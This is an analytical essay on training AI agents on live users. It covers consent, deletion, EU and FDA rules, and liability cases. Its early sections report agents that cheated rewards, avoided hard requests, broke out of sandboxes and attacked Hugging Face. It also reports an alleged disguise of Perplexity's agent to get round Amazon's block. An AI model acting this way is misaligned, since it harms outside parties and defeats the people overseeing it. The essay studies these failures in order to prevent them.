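None of these agents was learning from live users' requests or reactions, and many were only taking tests. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training. The incidents therefore can't show how often a refund agent that learns from ratings would harm a supplier.

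They do show that simulated training protects outsiders only while the agent stays isolated. Once an agent can reach the internet, by permission or by mistake, its errors can affect third parties even if it has no users.

Training also seems to have contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI found that attempts to probe its systems became more common during a training run that fed into the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, and that training had reinforced them. To test a similar explanation, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which it knew a model could cheat, then ran the trained model through simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated environment and attacked simulated outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much.

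Anthropic chose those environments for their flaws, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary mix of tasks would have this effect. In the spring, though, Anthropic had found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using, including opportunities to cheat and tasks that didn't work. Even minor reward hacks are therefore worth fixing quickly in live training. Composer's needless questions did little harm, but a model that repeatedly earns reward by cheating may become more willing to cheat in more harmful ways.

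Impossible tasks made the July incident worse. Before it, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. A shop's agent also faces impossible tasks, such as a refund request that the shop's rules forbid. It needs a way to stop that doesn't lower its reward, such as an honest refusal or a transfer to staff. OpenAI has begun rewarding models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely. The shop should monitor how often its agent stops, in case it starts to avoid hard requests as Composer did.

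Ordinary product safeguards can also make harmful behavior much less likely. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and harness could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. In the exposure example, a hundredfold drop in the error rate would cut the expected harm from 21 to 0.2, as much as limiting the version to 1% of traffic. The finding comes from one kind of evaluation, and the safeguards might help much less with a refund agent that cheats in different ways.

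Someone also has to act on the warnings. An OpenAI team had seen signs of unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't understand the significance of those signs. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A shop needs a similar rule, and someone on duty who can switch off refunds without asking permission.

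### Whether small live trials find faults sooner

Supporters of live training can argue that keeping an agent in simulation only postpones its failures until release, when everyone encounters them at once. A small, supervised trial would reveal them earlier, while few people are exposed.

The 2026 incidents give this argument some support. In a later assessment, Anthropic said its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a deliberately faulty hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but it still finds the worst behaviours hard to identify in advance. New models can also behave differently from old ones. OpenAI wrote in July that earlier models would stop at a restriction and return to the user, whereas a new one often kept trying. However, it gave an example from an internal evaluation, so this difference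 could be found without exposing customers to the model.

Small trials also make full supervision possible. At 1% of traffic, the version in the exposure example takes about 2,100 actions in five hours. If each review takes a minute, seven people could review every action as it happens. At full exposure, this would take almost 700 people.

But the argument works best for faults that are common, easy to see and easy to repair. A harmful action that occurs once in 10,000 times will probably not appear in a five-hour trial at 1%. A supplier who receives a false claim may never realise it's false, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that third parties weren't harmed. Limiting the number of users also doesn't limit what a single agent can reach. The OpenAI evaluation had no customers, yet its agents still broke into Hugging Face.

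Having staff approve the agent's emails to suppliers offers the benefit of a small trial without most of the risk. Staff see every false claim the agent drafts, and suppliers receive only the emails staff approve. The agent can still learn from which drafts staff approve and how they edit them, but it won't learn how suppliers would have reacted to the rejected ones.

A 1% trial is of little use to a shop with 300 requests a day, since it would cover only three customers a day. Instead, the new version could draft a reply to every request for two weeks, with staff checking each draft before sending it. Staff would read 4,200 drafts in total, which would take about ten hours a day at two minutes each. The agent could then start sending replies itself, but only the kinds that staff almost never had to change. Refunds would stay capped, and a person would still approve every email to a supplier.

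## Consent, data rights and legal duties

Staff who approve an agent's emails can stop some of its mistakes, but their approval doesn't mean that the customer or the supplier has agreed to take part in its training. A shop that trains on live requests needs three separate permissions:

- to use a person's words and actions as training data
- to serve her with a model that is still changing
- to act on people who have agreed to nothing, such as the supplier.

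Training an agent on logged conversations requires only permission to use the data. In online training, a customer who refuses to share her data may still be served a new, untried version of the agent. She also can't consent on behalf of a third party the agent deals with, such as a supplier.

Cursor's *Terms of Service* allow the company to train on a user's content only if she has explicitly agreed. Its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* ties this permission to a setting called Privacy Mode. Cursor doesn't train on her data while the setting is on, but if she turns it off, Cursor may store her code, prompts and editor actions and train on them.

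Programmers who turn on Cursor's Privacy Mode can apparently keep their data out of training and still use each new version of the model. Jackson and colleagues release new Composer checkpoints through Auto, and nothing in Cursor's description of Privacy Mode excludes people who turn it on from receiving them.

The contract probably allows this, because it lets Cursor change the service at any time without notice. Accepting that term is weak consent to being exposed to new checkpoints. Cursor also promises to label beta services and keep them optional, but that promise is hard to apply to a checkpoint that replaces the normal model several times a day.

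### What users have agreed to

The three companies treat individuals differently and businesses much alike:

| | Cursor | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Training only with explicit agreement | Training unless the user turns the setting off | Training unless the user opts out |
| Businesses | Privacy Mode on by default for teams | Outside the consumer training terms | No training unless the organisation opts in |
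| Storage | No fixed period in its data overview | Up to five years with training on, otherwise normally 30 days | No fixed period in its training policy |
| What a refusal doesn't cover | Storage of prompts that trigger abuse checks | Rated or safety-flagged conversations | Rated conversations |

Administrators can lock Privacy Mode on for a whole organisation, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*. Some models can be used only if their provider retains data, so Cursor leaves them off until an administrator approves them.

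Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes the current arrangement as giving users a choice. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are fair, because existing users had to make a selection after 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude, and the new policy allowed training unless they disabled it.

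OpenAI turns data sharing on by default for its Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* An opt-out applies only to new conversations. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs-down, OpenAI may still use the whole conversation for training, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Codex, the company's coding agent, has a separate setting for training on full environments, which can hold far more than the user typed. Changing the ordinary ChatGPT setting doesn't affect the Codex one. For business developers, OpenAI's rule since March 2023 has been not to train on their data unless they opt in, according to *Your data*.

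None of these terms distinguish between training a model once a year on old chats and updating it every five hours, then immediately serving it to the same people. A user who agrees to the first use of her data therefore learns little about the second.

### Learning only from people who leave training on

Refusals and default settings also change what the model learns. Suppose a coding agent handles 100,000 sessions a day, 60,000 from company teams and 40,000 from individuals. The developer excludes every team, and 30% of individuals opt out. The agent then learns from 28,000 sessions a day, all from individuals.

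If an update raises the share of accepted edits by 3 percentage points among individuals and lowers it by 4 among teams, the training data will show a gain of about 3 points. The average across all users is

0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = −1.2 points

Training will nevertheless favour the update. Reweighting, the remedy for missing survey answers, can't help here, because no team session ever enters the data.

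A developer could pay some companies to take part, or test each version with teams that have agreed to it. Cursor's terms also let it improve the service using technical logs and other "usage data", which excludes content. This data might reveal a fall in quality among teams. However, the terms don't make clear whether a record showing only that someone accepted a suggestion is usage data or content. A developer should settle that before using the record as a reward.

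The exception for ratings adds a smaller distortion, because people who have opted out are represented only when they feel strongly enough to rate a reply.

### Other people's data

A refund conversation may contain the address of the customer's sister, a courier's name and an email from the supplier. The customer or the shop included these details, and these third parties were never shown a privacy setting.

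Companies deal with this mostly by contract. Cursor requires users to confirm that they have all the rights needed for it to process what they submit, and to cover Cursor's costs if a third party claims that the input violated their privacy. An organisation that chooses to share data with OpenAI must also confirm that it has the appropriate permissions. These clauses determine who pays if something goes wrong, but they can't create a permission that the third party never gave.

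According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company doesn't train on raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, but may do so if that content is copied into the chat. These rules don't seem to settle whether it may train on Claude's summary of a connected file, which is part of the conversation but not raw content. An agent that reads a supplier's email and repeats half of it to the customer could similarly make the supplier's data eligible for training.

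In Europe, a company needs a legal ground for using personal data even when it didn't get the data from the person concerned. Consent is one ground, and the company's "legitimate interest" is another. Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, explains how legitimate interest applies to AI models. The company must identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and check that the person's interests and rights don't outweigh its own. The board gives weight to what people can reasonably expect. For example, a courier might expect a shop to keep a complaint about a late parcel, but is less likely to expect the complaint to be used to train a model for other shops.

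The simplest protection is to keep such data out of training. The shop can replace names and addresses, and leave out supplier emails that the update doesn't need. Removing names won't protect a supplier's prices or the design of a new seal, so the shop also needs a rule for confidential business information.

### What deletion can still reach

When a user deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from her history immediately and from its main storage within 30 days, and stops using it for future training. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* also says the data stays in models already trained and in training runs under way.

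If a developer trains each new generation of models from scratch, keeping that promise eventually removes the chat's influence. With repeated live updates, each version starts from the weights of the previous one, so leaving a conversation out of the next update doesn't remove what the model already learned from it. If a company updates its model every five hours and a customer deletes a conversation ten days after the company trained on it, 48 later versions have already inherited its influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative contrasts this with an agent that looks things up in stored documents, where deleting the document is enough, and notes that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

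The amount of personal data a model's weights hold depends partly on the training method. A pass-or-fail reward carries very little information, although it can still make a reply that contains somebody's address more likely. Supervised fine-tuning on users' own text, as with Tencent's completion model, gives a model more opportunity to memorise an address. A developer who trains on written lessons, as Dong and colleagues do, can remove names from them first.

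In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, deliberately or through ordinary questions, is insignificant. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, the board thinks an authority could order the developer to erase the dataset or even the model. In its 2025 recommendations, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, accepts that cost or technical difficulty may sometimes justify refusing a person's request to exercise their data rights, but it expects developers to plan for those rights from the beginning.

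American regulators have ordered the deletion of models too. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app it accused of keeping pictures after users closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those pictures, along with the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

A shop could prepare for deletion requests by rebuilding its agent every three months from an older checkpoint, using only the conversations it may still keep. Most of those conversations come from versions of the agent that no longer exist, so the rebuild would be logged training, with all the problems of stale data. The shop would also have to retire any fallback version that had learned from the deleted conversations. Until the rebuild, the shop can honestly tell the customer that it has deleted her conversation, but not that it has removed the conversation's effect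 on the agent.

### Systems that keep learning under EU law

The EU's AI Act has rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and judging whether people can get credit. The rules usually don't cover an ordinary refund agent or coding assistant, but they are a useful guide to what a regulator might ask.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) requires developers to eliminate feedback loops, in which a system's biased output influences its later input, or reduce them as far as possible. For example, a hiring tool might learn from the performance reviews of people the company hires. If it begins by underrating applicants with career gaps, the company will hire few of them, and the tool will receive few reviews that could correct its mistake. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025)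 treats such loops as one cause of distribution shift, in which the data a model receives in use differs from its training data.

One remedy is to explore by interviewing some applicants whom the tool would have rejected. This affects the applicants as well as the data. The company has to decide how many interviews to assign this way and whether to tell people about them.

When a change may affect a high-risk system's compliance with the Act, the system should normally go through a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that keep learning. A change doesn't count as a "substantial modification" if the provider determined it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the assessment must have covered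 the change.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that current frameworks, including this Act, assume a clear line between development and deployment. The drafters foresaw that some systems would cross that line, but their exception covers only changes determined in advance. A provider of the hiring tool could plan weekly updates with a fixed limit on drift, a minimum accuracy for each group of applicants, and a version to restore if accuracy falls below that minimum. Stating only that the tool will learn whatever recruiters reward would hardly meet the condition.

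These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*). The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national assessment bodies.

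### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration has specified in more detail what such a plan must contain. Its 2019 proposal, which prompted the work on bio-creep, is now an established regulatory route. Congress wrote "predetermined change control plans" into law in December 2022, and the agency finalised guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

A manufacturer submits the plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. For example, a company might propose to retrain an X-ray tool on images from new scanners, release it only if it still finds a stated share of tumours in a separate test set, and tell hospitals what has changed. If the agency authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each. The plan would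 not cover a different use, such as diagnosing children when the original device was for adults.

The FDA and the EU both allow updates within limits set beforehand. They differ mainly in who checks the limits. The FDA reviews a device company's plan, while the EU lets providers of many stand-alone high-risk systems assess themselves. Neither approach suits a model that may learn any behaviour users reward. A shop that borrowed the idea might let updates change how its agent words a refusal, but not who gets a refund.

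### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are in dispute over permission to act on a third party's site. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop for them. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that the agent broke Amazon's rules by posing as an ordinary browser and that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's systems without authorisation. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a user should have the same access as the user.

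In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's agent from password-protected Amazon accounts. She found that Amazon was likely to show that Perplexity had the users' permission but not Amazon's. The federal appeals court suspended her order later that month. Neither ruling was a final decision on whether Perplexity had broken the law.

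Perplexity's argument has some merit. A customer may ask a friend to place an order for her, and if a shop could ban every outside agent, it could easily keep customers from comparing prices. But Amazon bears costs the customer doesn't see, such as security checks, and it can't hold her responsible for everything an agent does.

Amazon alleged that when it blocked Comet, Perplexity changed the software within a day to get around the block. During live training, an agent rewarded for completed purchases could learn to do something similar without anyone deciding that it should, because disguised visits would succeed more often than visits that openly identified the agent. Developers should therefore treat a website's refusal as a reason to stop, and should not reward purchases that get around it.

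### Who answers for an agent's statements

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot concerned a discount worth a few hundred dollars. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's rules didn't allow claims after travel, and it refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and Moffatt had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another.

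Decisions of this tribunal don't bind other courts, and later cases have depended on their facts. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters faced accusations of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the claim and ChatGPT carried warnings about errors. Moffatt, by contrast, had relied on an airline's description of its own fares. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, also in 2025, a Florida federal judge allowed a mother's product-liability and negligence claims over her son's death to proceed. The companies later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the chatbot's design had contributed to the death.

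A refund agent is much closer to Air Canada's chatbot than to ChatGPT. If it tries a new answer during training and promises a customer 60 days to return a bottle, the shop should expect to honour the promise. Saying that the agent was still being trained is no better an excuse than Air Canada's attempt to blame its chatbot.

Frequent updates complicate the evidence because, as the Oxford Martin initiative points out, harm could come from the original training, from later learning or from the interaction between them. The cause may matter if the shop wants its model provider to share the cost. The shop should record which checkpoint wrote each message and keep that checkpoint until the period for claims has passed. Cursor's terms make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but a supplier who never signed such a contract hasn't accepted that risk.

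### Whether live training is an experiment on people

Live training resembles an experiment. The developer varies what people receive, measures their reactions and uses the results. Some people get worse answers so that later users can get better ones. Medical researchers would normally have to explain the risks and let patients decline.

For *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) changed the mix of positive and negative posts that 689,003 Facebook users saw for a week. The effects on what those users wrote were tiny, but many people objected because Facebook had relied on its general terms instead of asking users for their consent. The journal later published a note of concern about consent and the lack of a way to opt out.

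The usual defense of training agents on live users is that companies test products all the time. A shop that rewrites its refund page without testing it also exposes customers to something unproven, and may never learn that the old page was better. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) found that people often disapprove of randomly assigning two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. That objection is hard to defend if both options are reasonable and nobody knows which works better.

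This reply is convincing for an A/B test between two versions that staff have examined, but less so for live training, where nobody has chosen the next behaviour in advance. The simulated chatbot that encouraged harmful habits in 2% of its users had learned a policy that no developer would have proposed. US rules on human research don't settle the matter, since they mainly cover publicly funded studies and many companies fall outside them.

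Risk, disclosure and a way to refuse separate the acceptable cases from the others better than the word "experiment" does:

| Case | What someone may lose | Does she know? | Can she refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code suggestion from a new checkpoint | A few seconds | If she has read about the training | Yes, by choosing another model |
| New wording for a refused refund | Patience | Only if the shop tells her | Only if the shop offers an alternative |
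| New rule for granting refunds | $54.04 | Only if the shop tells her | Only if the shop offers an alternative |
| New style of claim to a supplier | Money and staff time | Usually not | Usually not |

A short notice would be enough for the code suggestion. The refund customer needs more, because she has already bought the bottle and can't take her request to another shop. A message at the start could tell her that the shop is still training the agent, and offer one button to keep her conversation out of training and another to reach the retained version or a member of staff. Customers who press the second button will differ from the rest, so the shop still needs a randomly chosen comparison group among those who don't press it.

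The supplier can't press either button. Before training begins, the shop can ask the supplier whether it will accept emails from an agent that is still learning, and give it a person to contact. If the supplier declines, a person at the shop can write the emails instead.
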